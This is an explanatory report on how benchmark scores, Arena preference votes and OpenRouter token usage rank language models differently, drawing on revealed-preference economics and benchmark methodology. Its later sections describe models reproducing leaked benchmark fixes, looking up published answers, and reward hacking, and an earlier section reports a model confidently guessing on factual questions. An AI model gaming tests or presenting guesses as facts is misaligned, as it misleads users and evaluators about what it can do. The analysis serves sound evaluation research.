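# Benchmark Rankings, Preference Votes and Real Usage: What Each Shows About Language Models

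## What are the rival rankings of language models, and how far do they disagree?

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions, writes prose and code, and increasingly carries out longer jobs with the help of other software. On November 22, 2026, the text ranking of Arena (2026), a site where people vote on models' answers, listed 427 models. Companies choosing a model and people following the field use rankings based on four kinds of evidence: scores on tests, votes between pairs of answers, records of how much people use each model, and reports from programmers who work with them. These sources often put different models first. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a well-known index of test scores, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in votes, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek led in use on a large marketplace for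 model access.

### Where the rankings come from

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Universities, AI companies and independent testing firms write benchmarks and run them on many models to compare the scores. Each data point is one graded attempt at one task. In FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, the task is to change a real open-source program, and the grade depends on whether the program's maintainer would accept the change. The practice predates today's chatbots. GLUE, a set of nine tests of English understanding that many laboratories used to compare their models, dates from 2018.

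No benchmark covers everything, so some organizations combine each model's scores on several benchmarks into one number, called a capability index. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on October 27, 2026. It is a weighted average of nine benchmarks, with a quarter of the weight each for office work, coding, science and general knowledge. According to the firm's account of its method, FrontierCode's 132 coding tasks make up 15 percent of the index, as do AA-Omniscience's 3,000 factual questions. One coding task therefore counts for roughly as much as 23 factual questions. The research institute Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index by statistically inferring how hard each benchmark is, from the results of models that took the same tests, and then placing every model on a common scale. Epoch set this arbitrary scale so that two older models,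 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score 130 and 150.

A preference arena ranks models by visitors' votes, without an answer key. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models chosen at random each answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The best-known arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, was later renamed LMArena, and is now called Arena. By spring 2025 it had become the "go-to leaderboard" for the most capable systems, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study critical of the site. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, put the total at 3.5 million votes in September 2025, and the text ranking of November 2026 uses 9.2 million. Arena converts the votes into ratings on a scale like the one used for chess players. A model rated 100 points above another should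 win about 64 of every 100 votes between them that pick a winner.

Usage share is a model's part of all use on a platform. It can be measured in tokens, requests, users or money, and the figure means little unless the unit is named. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, in which companies count and bill a model's input and output. The usage ranking that appears most often in the sources for 2026 comes from OpenRouter, a company founded in 2023 that gives developers a single connection to models from many suppliers. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, the company adds up the tokens in both prompts and answers, and lists variants of the same model separately. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* gives the volume as 7.18 trillion tokens for a week in November 2025 and 210 trillion for the week that ended on November 22, 2026, about 29 times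 as many.

Two more terms help in reading such counts. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that many companies can host it and compete to sell access. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 such models, applies the term regardless of the license or how little else the developer discloses. In agentic use, software calls a model many times, with tools, to finish one task, so a single task can consume a lot of text, most of which no person reads. Artificial Analysis, for example, allows a model up to 500 turns per task in its own tests of office work.

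Developer reports, finally, are what programmers say about models in surveys, bug reports and public complaints. A data point is one survey answer or one account of something that went wrong. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has surveyed its users every year since 2011 and added questions about AI tools in 2023. Developer reports seldom rank individual models, so they are hard to compare with the other three. But they come from people who have dealt with the consequences of accepting a model's work, which Arena voters usually have not.

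### The same models in three rankings

New rankings by test scores, votes and token use all appeared in mid-November 2026. For test scores, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the top of the index on November 17, but the scores of the three lower-placed models date from the launch of version 5 three weeks earlier. For votes, Arena's page lists the top fifteen places on November 22, and lower places come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of the same week by the Chinese technology site IT之家. For token use, Yicai Global names only the top four models, so we know only that the others ranked lower.

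| Model (company) | Intelligence Index, Nov 17 | Arena text ranking, Nov 22 | OpenRouter tokens, week to Nov 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 1st | 8th (rating 1,502) | missing (below 4th) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 2nd | missing (not in first 15) | missing (below 4th) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | place missing; 60 points | 1st (1,527) | missing (below 4th) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | place missing; 59 points | 5th (1,507) | missing (below 4th); 8th on Oct 5–11 |
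| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | place missing; 46 points on Oct 27 | 29th (1,482) | missing (below 4th) |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | place missing; 32 points on Oct 27 | 30th | missing (below 4th); 9th in early September |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, version 1017 (DeepSeek) | place missing; 32 points on Oct 27 | missing | 1st (65 trillion) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | missing | below 30th (1,476) | 3rd (12.2 trillion) |

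A name in the left-hand column does not always refer to quite the same product in each ranking. Developers let customers choose how much effort a model puts into an answer, and Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. The index figures for the leading models are for their top settings. Arena tested Opus 5.5 at a setting named "high", and OpenRouter's count does not separate usage by setting.

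The index and Arena agree more than the first rows suggest. Five of the eight models appear in both rankings, which put eight of their ten pairs in the same order. Both exceptions involve Claude Fable 5.2, which is first on the index and eighth in Arena. Eight hand-picked models are not enough to establish a general rate of agreement. Fable 5.2's lower place in Arena also reflects a small rating gap. It trails Gemini 4 Carbon by 25 points, which corresponds to Carbon winning about 54 of every 100 decided votes between them. Only two points separate the models in seventh to tenth place, and IT之家 advises its readers to treat differences within the margin of error as ties.

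Other differences are harder to put down to noise. No OpenAI model appears in Arena's top fifteen, although OpenAI held second place on the index. Arena lists a new model only after it has received enough votes, which may explain why GPT-6.2 Astra, then only days old, is missing. But GPT-6 Astra is missing too, although it had been out since September and was one point behind the index leader in late October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did better in Arena than on the index. It scored 50 on the index in October, eight points below Claude Opus 5.5, but in November it was second in Arena, 13 rating points above Opus 5.5.

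The disagreement is much larger when the index is compared with token usage. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 65 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, 31 percent of OpenRouter's total. Its index score of 32 was 26 points behind the leader at the time, and below even the 36 scored by Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), published in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also led in the week of October 5 to 11, with 41 trillion tokens, and that Chinese models took the first five places. Claude Opus 5.5 came eighth with 5 trillion, even after doubling its volume within the week, but by the end of October it led the new version of the Intelligence Index.

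The token ranking also changes quickly. In early September, a preview of Tencent's Hy4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna held the top two places. Five weeks later, the Tencent model was fifth and the OpenAI model had dropped out of the top five. A year earlier, in November 2025, only one Chinese model was in the top nine. Arena's top places change too, but an older model can stay there much longer. Claude Opus 4.6 was still seventh in November 2026, one point above Fable 5.2.

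Rankings based on test scores also differ from one another. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance, while Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first. They also judged Google's Gemini 4 Neon "still overrated" in the same week that Arena's voters ranked it third. The disagreement in September was smaller. Epoch's index gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Artificial Analysis (2026) had the two tied.

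A good deal depends on which tests go into the average. On the nine benchmarks in version 5 of the Intelligence Index, six different models took first place at least once. One of the six was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, and still finished 12 points behind the overall leader. Under the previous version of the index, the best model in the open-weight group had trailed the leader by only 3 points. (Artificial Analysis counts Kimi K3.1 Pro in that group, although Moonshot AI had not yet released its weights.)

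Some of these rankings may well be wrong. A benchmark can contain bad tasks, voters can be misled, and a few heavy customers can account for most of a token count. But every ranking may also be accurate about what it measures. The model that is best at hard scientific tasks may not be the one whose answers people like best, or the one developers run for trillions of tokens, where price matters a lot. Errors in a ranking need correcting, but if the rankings measure different things, readers have to work out which one matters for their purpose.

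Many users care less about a model's rank than about whether it works dependably and is truthful, including about what it does not know. A high rank guarantees neither. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the Intelligence Index, yet Artificial Analysis found that at maximum effort it guessed on 59 percent of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. Such guessing affects only 5 percent of the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

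The argument for usage as the better guide here is that people presumably stop paying for a model that lets them down. Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chu that the October token ranking amounted to an endorsement of the Chinese models' capabilities, stability and cost-effectiveness. OpenRouter, which produces the ranking, states that it measures "adoption, not quality". If Tian is right, 41 trillion tokens in a week are evidence that a model is reliable and perhaps honest, but on OpenRouter's description they show only that developers used it heavily.

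## When does a choice show what a user values?

Tian's reading of the token count applies an old method from economics, which is to infer what people want from what they buy. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference, as opposed to a stated preference, which a person reports when asked. The method supports weaker conclusions than people who cite usage figures tend to assume.

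### Samuelson's proposal

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. Economists had by then stopped treating utility as a measurable quantity of satisfaction, but Samuelson complained that much of their analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He wanted a theory that started from purchases, which anyone can observe. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) gives the principle in its modern form: a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when she could have bought another reveals that she prefers the first. Samuelson added a consistency condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, that a consumer who reveals a preference for bundle x over bundle y must not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion.

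Suppose a developer spends $25 a month on two models. In January, model A costs $2 per million tokens and model B costs $1. In February, the prices swap. The table shows what she buys in January and two ways she might spend the $25 in February.

| | Tokens bought (millions) | Cost at January prices | Cost at February prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 of A, 5 of B | $25 | $20 |
| February, consistent | 15 of A, 5 of B | $35 | $25 |
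| February, inconsistent | 5 of A, 10 of B | $20 | $25 |

If she buys 15 million tokens of A and 5 million of B in February, her choices satisfy the condition. She could have repeated her January purchase for $20, so she reveals that she prefers the new bundle. Her January choice does not contradict this, because the new bundle would have cost $35 in January. If she instead buys 5 million of A and 10 million of B, she violates the condition, because in each month she could have bought the other month's bundle for $20 but did not.

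Later economists extended the condition to longer chains, so that a consumer may not reveal a preference for x over y, y over z and z over x. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases passes a slightly relaxed version of this test exactly when some utility function can account for the whole record. A utility function here assigns each bundle a number so that the consumer always buys the affordable bundle with the highest number. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a book chapter on the foundations of economics, explains that these numbers mark places in a ranking and do not measure pleasure or usefulness. If a developer's choices pass the test, they therefore fit some ranking, which could be based on the models' accuracy or on how much she likes the companies that make them.

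Failing the test does not prove that she is confused, either. Her work may have changed between January and February, or one of the models may have. The set of options can also carry information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Similarly, a developer might prefer a supplier's old model to a rival's, then reasonably switch to the rival's when the supplier releases a new version, because she expects the old one to be withdrawn soon.

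### From a choice to an opinion about quality

Some economists take a preference to be only a pattern in someone's choices. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes revealed preference theory as starting with choice and using the preference ordering only to represent it formally. On that reading, "developers prefer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash" means only that they use it. Their usage is evidence of quality only if it also shows what they think of the options.

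A choice shows what a user values only when combined with what the user believes about the options. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison because he doesn't know that Juliet is alive. Eloping with her was still one of his options, so if we ignored his beliefs, we would conclude that he preferred death to eloping. People choosing from hundreds of models must often be similarly unaware of what their options are.

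For a developer's use of model A to show that she thinks it better than model B, at least four things have to hold:

- B was available to her, and she knew enough about it to consider it. An employee whose company has bought access to one model has revealed nothing about the others.
- Price and speed do not explain the choice. She may think B gives better answers and still use A because it costs a tenth as much or replies at once.
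- She can perceive the quality in question. If A and B differ only in how often they invent a legal citation, and she never checks citations, her choice cannot reflect the difference.
- She bears the result. A shop that installs a chatbot for customer service pays the bill for the model, while its customers put up with most of the wrong answers.

A user who pays more for model A when she could have had model B for less must see something in A that is worth the extra money to her. Choosing the cheaper model shows only that she prefers it at that saving. She may think the two are equally good, or that the more expensive one is much better but not worth the price for a task like sorting emails. Heavy use of an expensive model is therefore stronger evidence of perceived quality than equally heavy use of a cheap one, and a token count that combines the two loses that information.

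### The case for trusting usage

Some users come close to meeting all four conditions. One example is a small software company that runs the same job every night, pays for it out of its own revenue, notices when the output breaks, and can switch models by changing a line of code. If it has tried several models and stays with one, it has good reason to think that model is the best for the job at that price. Unlike a benchmark author, who has to guess which tasks matter and how much weight each deserves, the company judges models on its actual task and loses money if it chooses badly.

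Usage can also reflect qualities that nobody has thought to test. A programmer may value a model because it leaves alone the files she told it not to touch, or because it writes code in the style her colleagues use. To choose that model, she only needs to notice that her work goes better with it than with another, even if she can't name the quality or write a scoring rule for it.

Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist, gave the general argument in a 1968 lecture on competition as a "discovery procedure". He pointed out that a contest would be pointless if we knew beforehand who would win. Knowledge of which product suits which purpose is scattered among many buyers, who each know their own circumstances, and competition reveals it as they try products and shift their spending. The argument is serious when applied to language models, because no testing firm knows what a hospital's billing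 office in Lisbon needs from a model, and the office can find out in a week.

But buyers discover only what they can notice, so Hayek's argument is much stronger for some qualities of a model than for others.

### What a user can judge, and when

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished between search qualities, which a buyer can judge before buying, and experience qualities, which she can judge only after use. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of a tin of tuna is an experience quality. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which a buyer often cannot judge even after use, or can judge only at considerable expense. Their examples included the removal of an appendix, because the patient does not usually know whether it needed to come out.

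A single chatbot answer can have search, experience and credence qualities. Suppose someone asks for a lentil soup recipe that will help with her low iron. Clear numbered steps are a search quality, since she can check a sample for them before she pays for a subscription. The soup's taste is an experience quality, which she can judge once she eats it. The chatbot also tells her that a bowl supplies half the iron she needs in a day. The accuracy of that figure is a credence quality, because she can eat the soup every week for a year without learning whether it was right.

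Usage is good evidence about search and experience qualities, at least where people can switch easily. Cooks will leave a chatbot whose recipes taste awful, but they won't leave over a wrong figure for iron content that sounds plausible. The chatbot might even gain users from a more careful rival that declines to give a figure. Most of the guessing that Artificial Analysis measured in GPT-6.2 Astra is similarly hard for users to detect, because a person who had to ask can't tell a confident guess from a known fact. A test with an answer key has a clear advantage here because whoever wrote the key has already checked the facts.

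The same quality can fall into different classes for different people. Whether a piece of code handles leap years correctly is a credence quality for someone who cannot program, at least until a wrong date reveals the error. For a programmer with good automatic tests, it is an experience quality, because she can check it in seconds. Her decision to stay with a model therefore gives information about correctness that the non-programmer's decision does not, although a usage ranking may count both equally.

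### Choosing what one does not value

Even a well-informed person spending her own money can choose something that is not good for her. The economist Amartya Sen made this point in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", and the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reprints the central passage. Sen complained that economists give each person a single preference ordering and use it to represent her interests, her welfare, her view of what ought to happen and her actual behaviour. He wrote that someone for whom these never differed might be consistent but "must be a bit of a fool".

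A user's choice of model can follow their principles but harm their interests, or it can go against both. A doctor might use a weaker model that runs on her own computer because she believes patients' records should not leave the building. She gets worse answers and her paperwork takes longer, so her choice follows her principles but leaves her somewhat worse off. A student who wants to learn to write might let a chatbot draft every essay because he always has a deadline the next day. His choice goes against both his interests and his own view of what he should do. A usage ranking counts both choices as support for the chosen models.

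One reply is to define preference more narrowly, as a ranking of options by how much the person expects to benefit. In *Revealed-Preference Theory*, Hausman (2012) identifies this as one of two main readings of preference in Sen's work, the other being a ranking that represents choices. Hausman rejects the expected-benefit reading as a definition. It would not support the usage argument anyway, because if preferences are about expected benefit, the doctor's choice does not reveal her preference.

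The student's case is more worrying for anyone who ranks products by use, because a company could make it more common without meaning to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of this problem for social media. It starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been right if it had held salad.

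In their model a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and views items such as posts or videos one after another. After each item there is a probability p that the impulsive side wants more, in which case the user goes on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides. It gets an average value v from each item for as long as it remains interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. The reflective side decides whether to visit at all, and it allows for the fact that the impulsive side may keep her there too long. If she visits, then on average:

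items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the user's reflective side wants. The second covers the rest, when each further item increases use but reduces benefit.

For example, if W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.8, the user's reflective side wants five items on average. With no impulsive pull (p = 0), she views five items and gains 2.5 units. At a p of 0.5, she views six but gains only 1.5 units, and at about 0.71 she views 7.5 and gains nothing. If the pull is any stronger, she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only the pull varies, use is greatest at the setting where the user gains nothing.

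Suppose the platform instead makes its content more worthwhile, so that with p still at zero the reflective side wants 7.5 items. The user again views 7.5 items, but this time she gains 3.75 units. Session length is the same in both cases, so a platform that measures only session length cannot distinguish them. The platform in this model is trying to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it mistakes their behaviour for their preference.

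Heavy use is not necessarily a bad sign, because content can be both more tempting and more valuable. In another of the paper's examples, use and benefit rise together at first, then diverge. The model also rests on a judgment that the reflective side's preferences are the person's actual ones. Someone who thinks people know best how to spend their evenings could reject that judgment, and session data could not settle the dispute.

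The paper contains no data on chatbots, and how well its findings apply to them depends on the kind of use. A companion app that people talk to late at night seems similar to the chips example, and flattery can make a chatbot tempting without making it helpful. An automated coding job that runs overnight seems much less similar, since no user is present to be tempted. For consumer apps, the paper's model suggests that repeat visits are better evidence of benefit than long visits, even though long visits raise token counts, because the user's reflective side decides whether to visit.

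### From values to choice probabilities

Samuelson's condition is too strict for most real data because people often choose inconsistently. A developer who sends a job to model A on Monday and an identical job to model B on Tuesday has violated it, if nothing else changed. Researchers who want to estimate how much users value each model therefore need a theory that allows for some randomness. They usually use the logit choice model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed for consumer choice in the 1970s.

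Random utility theory splits the worth of each option into two parts. Model A has a value a, which is the same on every occasion, plus a random taste, which covers everything the researcher cannot see, such as the user's mood or a quirk of the task. Model B has a value b plus its own random taste. The user picks the model with the higher total, so she picks A whenever B's random taste exceeds A's by less than a − b.

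To get a probability from this, we need to know how the random tastes vary. The logit model assumes that they are independent and all follow the same bell-like curve with a long right tail, the Gumbel distribution. The reason for this choice is mostly convenience. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws falls below any number x with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)), where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Putting a − b in place of x gives:

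P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b))) = exp(a)/(exp(a) + exp(b))

With more options, A has to beat the best of the rest. The highest of several Gumbel totals is itself a Gumbel total, with the value ln(exp(b) + exp(c) + …), where ln is the natural logarithm. Using that value in place of b gives the general formula:

P(A) = exp(a)/(exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(c) + …)

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had arrived at the two-option form in 1952 through their work on paired comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, each competitor has a positive strength, and A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we let strength be exp(value), this is the logit formula for two options. The same equation can therefore describe a developer choosing between two suppliers and an Arena visitor voting between two answers.

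On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so one point equals ln(10)/400, or about 0.00576 units of value. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, in first place, led Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 29th, by 45 points, or 0.259 units. The probability that Carbon wins a decided vote between them is 1/(1 + exp(−0.259)), or 0.564, so voters would prefer the 29th model in about 44 of 100 decided votes.

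Only the differences between these values matter, because adding 10 to every value leaves all the probabilities the same. Five terrible models therefore produce as clear a ranking as five excellent ones, unless the data include people who chose to use none of them. The size of a difference is also relative to the size of the random part, so a win rate near one half might mean that users find two models almost equally good, or that they see a real difference but choose carelessly.

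A value inferred from users' choices reflects everything that consistently affects those choices, including price, speed and a familiar name, so it may not measure quality. Economists who estimate demand for models split this value into separate terms for factors such as test scores and price, but this helps only if they have measured the factors that matter.

The assumption that random tastes are independent leads to wrong predictions when two options are nearly the same. Suppose that models A and B have equal values and each gets half of all use. B's developer then lists a second version that users cannot tell from the first. With three equal values, the logit formula gives each listing a third, so A drops from 50 percent to 33 percent. But A's users have no reason to leave, so A should keep its half while B's two versions split the other half. Economists usually illustrate this problem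 with red and blue buses, but it applies directly to OpenRouter's ranking, which lists variants of the same model separately.

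## What does a benchmark ranking measure, and what does it miss?

A benchmark avoids several of the problems with inferring quality from people's choices, because every model gets the same tasks and nobody picks a model for its price or familiar name. But the people who build the benchmark choose the tasks, define success and decide how much each success adds to the score.

### From a task to a score

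SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test from 2024, has 500 tasks from twelve open-source projects. Each task is a real bug report or feature request that the project's programmers have already dealt with. The model gets the text of the report or request and the code as it stood at the time. Its proposed change must pass two sets of hidden tests, one to check that it solves the problem and one to check that it doesn't break anything else. The score is the share of tasks on which the change passes every test.

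Other work is harder to grade automatically. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, language models do much of the grading for the firm's Intelligence Index. On AA-Briefcase, a test that imitates office projects lasting several weeks, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share the judging, which reduces the risk of a judge favoring models from its own family. Part of the Briefcase rating comes from votes in which a judge model picks the better of two reports, and a variant of the Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into ratings.

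Prompts, tools and graders affect the score too. GDP.pdf is a set of 100 tasks about long professional documents. Its creator, Surge AI, sends each model the original file, while Artificial Analysis sends extracted text and page images and uses a different judge. The firm warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August, scores rose slightly even though the models being graded had not changed.

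Some benchmarks are also small. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so reliably solving one more raises a model's score by 1.5 percentage points. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which reduces the effect of chance on each task's result, but a different set of 66 tasks could still produce a different score.

### Two ways to build an index

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of results put on the same scale. Most results are already percentages. For AA-Briefcase, the firm converts a model's rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, with limits at 0 and 1. A model rated 1,000 gets a quarter of the 15 index points available, or 3.75, and another 100 rating points would add 0.75 index points.

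The weights can decide which model comes first. Here are invented scores for two models in the index's four categories:

| | Office work | Coding | Science | General knowledge | Index with equal weights | Index with 15% coding, 35% general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Model B | 50 | 45 | 60 | 57 | 53.0 | 54.2 |

Model A leads model B by 2 points with equal weights and trails by 2.2 when ten percentage points of weight move from coding to general knowledge. Moving five is enough to put B ahead by 0.1 points. Neither set of weights is wrong, but a programmer should probably choose A whichever one the index uses. Real models can be just as uneven. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for office work and 13.0 for science.

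Epoch's Capabilities Index has no weights for anyone to choose. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

This is the logit formula again, with a benchmark in place of the rival option. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Suppose one model scores 60 percent on a test of difficulty 155 and another scores 80 percent on a test of difficulty 140, both with a slope of 0.1. Solving for capability, C, gives about 159 for the first model and 154 for the second, so the model with the lower score ranks higher.

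The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models near its difficulty. Epoch gives the same difficulty, 145.4, to the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and to WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. But a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its score from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML.

Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from the scores alone, and reports a range of plausible values for each model. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10 and 90 percent. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper that set out the approach, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), but Epoch owns the index and runs it independently.

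The method still depends on judgment about what matters. Benchmarks with steep slopes and consistent results have the most influence on a model's estimate, whether or not anyone cares about the skill they test. If Epoch added ten mathematics benchmarks, mathematics would count for more. Using a single capability number also means assuming that models differ mainly in how much ability they have, rather than in what kind. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the one number with four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, which a single scale of difficulty can't represent.

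### Leaked answers and training toward the test

A model that has seen a benchmark's answers in training can score well without being able to do the work. Programming benchmarks are especially exposed because many of their tasks come from public projects whose original fixes are also online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 prompted three other models for up to 15 turns per task to draw out anything they had memorized. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced some original fixes or exact details of the task text. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

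OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent), including tests that required a function name the task never mentioned. Those 82 tasks make up 16 percent of the whole benchmark, so a model relying on skill alone would struggle to score much above 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them used details it remembered from the software's later release notes. With scores this close to the ceiling, differences in what models remember could easily determine which one ranks first.

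OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It retracted the advice after its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 percent of the new tasks were broken as well. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Some of the faults lower scores by rejecting correct solutions, but others raise them. For 9.4 percent of the tasks, the reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. A model with internet access may also be able to look up an answer instead of remembering it. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a test by the coding company Cursor, found that when models could no longer look up the published fixes, scores fell and two models swapped places on one benchmark.

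Leaked test questions can change the order of models as well as inflate their scores. Developers train on different data, and models differ in how much they remember, so there is no reason to expect leaks to help every model equally.

Developers can also raise a score without a leak by training on tasks that resemble the benchmark. Many use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever behavior an automatic grader rewards. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raised the concern that models trained this way will improve most at tasks that software can grade. Training on similar tasks is harder to demonstrate than leakage, because an outsider would need to know what the developer trained on.

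Keeping the tasks private prevents models from memorizing them. Cognition withholds the FrontierCode tasks for this reason, and Artificial Analysis uses 657 private tasks from AutomationBench, a test of routine office software. But a developer can write similar tasks for training, and outsiders can't audit a private benchmark the way OpenAI audited the public ones. FrontierCode also requires them to trust Cognition, which sells its own coding agent.

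### When everyone passes

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were at 166 and 164 on Epoch's index, both far above ARC-AGI's difficulty. Epoch's formula therefore gives them expected scores of about 99 and 98 percent on ARC-AGI, a gap that a few badly written puzzles could hide.

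*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 158 benchmarks, using scores that developers reported for 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. The average score, weighted toward stronger models, was already 89 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 38 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult expert questions. Yet developers reported scores for more models on AIME (61) than on Humanity's Last Exam (56). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 38 percent of model pairs were effectively tied, meaning their scores differed by no more than 2 percent of the range between the best and worst scores.

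Index builders respond by removing easy items. The physics benchmark CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but the Intelligence Index uses only 40 of them, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts. If one model solves those 30 and 20 of the rest, and another solves those 30 and 10 of the rest, they score 71 and 57 percent on the full set but 50 and 25 percent on the hard subset. The gap grows from 14 points to 25 although neither model has changed. This may partly explain why the best open-weight model fell further behind when the index moved to version 5.

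Easy problems can be the most useful part of a benchmark for a buyer, even though they don't help rank models. If two models both solve nearly every problem that resembles her work, she can choose the cheaper one, but she can't learn this from a ranking based only on the hardest problems. If many developers are in her position, we would expect cheap models to dominate token counts.

### Passing tests and doing acceptable work

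Even a fair test may check only part of what a user needs. In a 2025 study, METR tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the original programmers' tests in 38 percent of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's code changes by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but METR estimated that they needed another 26 minutes of human work each, on average, to fix problems such as missing documentation.

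In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. To measure how strict they were, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with a rate of 34 percent would get an adjusted score of 50 percent.

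After this adjustment, the automated scores were still 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Poor style was a common reason, but some changes broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

Human review also changed the order of the models. METR estimated, for each one, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person:

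| Model | Judged by automated tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

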